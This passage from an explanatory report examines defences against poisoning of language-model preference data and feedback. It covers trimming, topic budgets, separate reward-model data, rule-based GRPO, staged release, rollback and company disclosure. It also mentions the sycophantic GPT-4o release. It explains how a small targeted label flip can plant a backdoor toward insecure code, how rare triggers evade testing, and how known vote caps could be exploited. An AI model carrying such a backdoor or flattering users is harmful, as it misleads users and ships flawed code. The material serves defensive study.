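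Trimming has the opposite problem. Its guarantee limits only the average change, so it can hold while the attack succeeds. Suppose 100 of 100,000 comparisons concern the library in the running example, and an attacker flips 60 of them. That is 0.06% of the dataset, well within a budget of K = 100. With β = 1, no score can exceed 2, so these flips would shift the average gradient of ordinary DPO by at most 0.0012. But 60% of the labels about the library now favour insecure code. If the model learns that subject separately, its preference reverses, with a gap of ln(40/60), or about −0.4. Trimming removes the 60 false labels only if they are among the 100 highest scores.

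A developer could instead set a budget for each topic, but would have to decide in advance what counts as a topic. A narrow topic may also have too few honest ratings to outweigh malicious ones.

### Keeping outsiders out of one stage

If an attacker can reach only one training stage, another stage may block the attack. Developers often use the same public preference data to train both the chatbot and its reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate sources, or at least a trusted source for the reward model. They took answers from fully poisoned chatbots and had a clean reward model choose among them. It rarely chose an answer with the attacker's planted mention until most of the answers contained one.

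The researchers only simulated this defence and did not train a chatbot on the clean model's choices. The benefit also depended on the data. On Anthropic's dataset, a clean reward model preferred planted answers to the original good ones only 22% of the time, compared with 88% for a poisoned model. On the Reddit dataset, even the clean model preferred the planted answers 65% of the time, perhaps because another AI model had written them more fluently than Reddit's users write. Separation also fails if the same attacker contributes to both sources.

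A developer can also avoid preference labels altogether. Sanderson and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and fixed rules score them. Outsiders supply no labels, so attackers have none to poison. Sanderson and colleagues note one exception, when untrusted computers generate the answers.

Fixed rules work best for questions with checkable answers and are much less useful for judging tone or personal advice. In the running example, the rules would need to include a security test that recognises the flaw, because insecure code can pass a test that only checks whether it runs.

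### Why tests miss a trigger

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it by chance. If the trigger is the name of a library that one programming request in 50,000 mentions, a random test set of 10,000 requests has an 82% chance of not mentioning it. If one request does, the insecure answer lowers the overall score by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

OWASP recommends that developers hire people to attack the model and monitor its training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. Hired attackers may find a backdoor if they guess the right subject. Training loss looks less promising, since it barely differed between weak and strong backdoors in the *SilentCall* experiments. Developers can use the command monitor from the same paper without knowing the trigger, but it would be little help against insecure code.

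Testing can also miss behaviour that has no trigger. OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy when the company launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and said it was adding such tests.

### Staged release and rollback

Releasing a model to a few people first limits the harm even if nobody notices a problem. If 2,000 people ask about the library each week, a release to 1% of users exposes about 20 of them to the flaw. The flaw may still go unnoticed, because all 20 may accept code that runs.

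Rolling back to an older model works only if that model is clean. The company also has to remove the false votes from its records, or the model could learn the same behaviour again in the next update. A company that can't tell which votes came from the attacker may have to discard a whole period's feedback.

### What each developer can apply

| Defence | Open-source project | API provider | Product trained on feedback | Main cost |
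|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Yes, and outsiders can check them | Yes | Yes, if it can link each person's ratings | Storage and some privacy |
| Filters | Yes, but attackers can study published ones | Yes, including for customers' files | Yes, with little time if it updates within hours | Lost honest data |
| Review of contributors | For direct contributions, not web pages | For contractors and customers | For paid annotators, rarely for users | Time and fewer contributors |
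| Caps | Per contributor or website | Only useful if it trains on traffic | Yes | Less influence for honest experts |
| Robust training methods | If it uses preference data | For its own models, or as an option for customers | Yes | Worse results when there is little or no attack |
| Separate data for each stage | Yes, if it can find a second source | Yes | Yes | A second dataset |
| Staged release | Only before it publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Slower releases |
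| Rollback | It can publish a fix but not recall copies | Yes | Yes | Keeping a clean older version |

No single defence is enough. In tests of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks designed for another. An API provider that never trains on its traffic still needs defences for its web data and its paid annotators.

### What developers disclose

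Open-source projects such as Olmo 3 disclose the most, so outsiders can check what got through their filters. Chatbot Arena has described using bot protection, limits on voting speed and detection of malicious users, and in January 2025 it was adding logins. At that time it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. These defences protect a leaderboard, so they aren't evidence of what AI companies do with training data.

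OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say in their data policies how much weight a vote carries, so outsiders can't tell whether there is a cap on each account. They also don't say there whether they use a robust training method or separate the sources of their preference data.

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, because an attacker who knew that each account was capped at five votes would cast exactly five from each. They could still let independent auditors test the defences without publishing the thresholds. Until they do, outsiders can't tell a well-defended feedback system from an undefended one.
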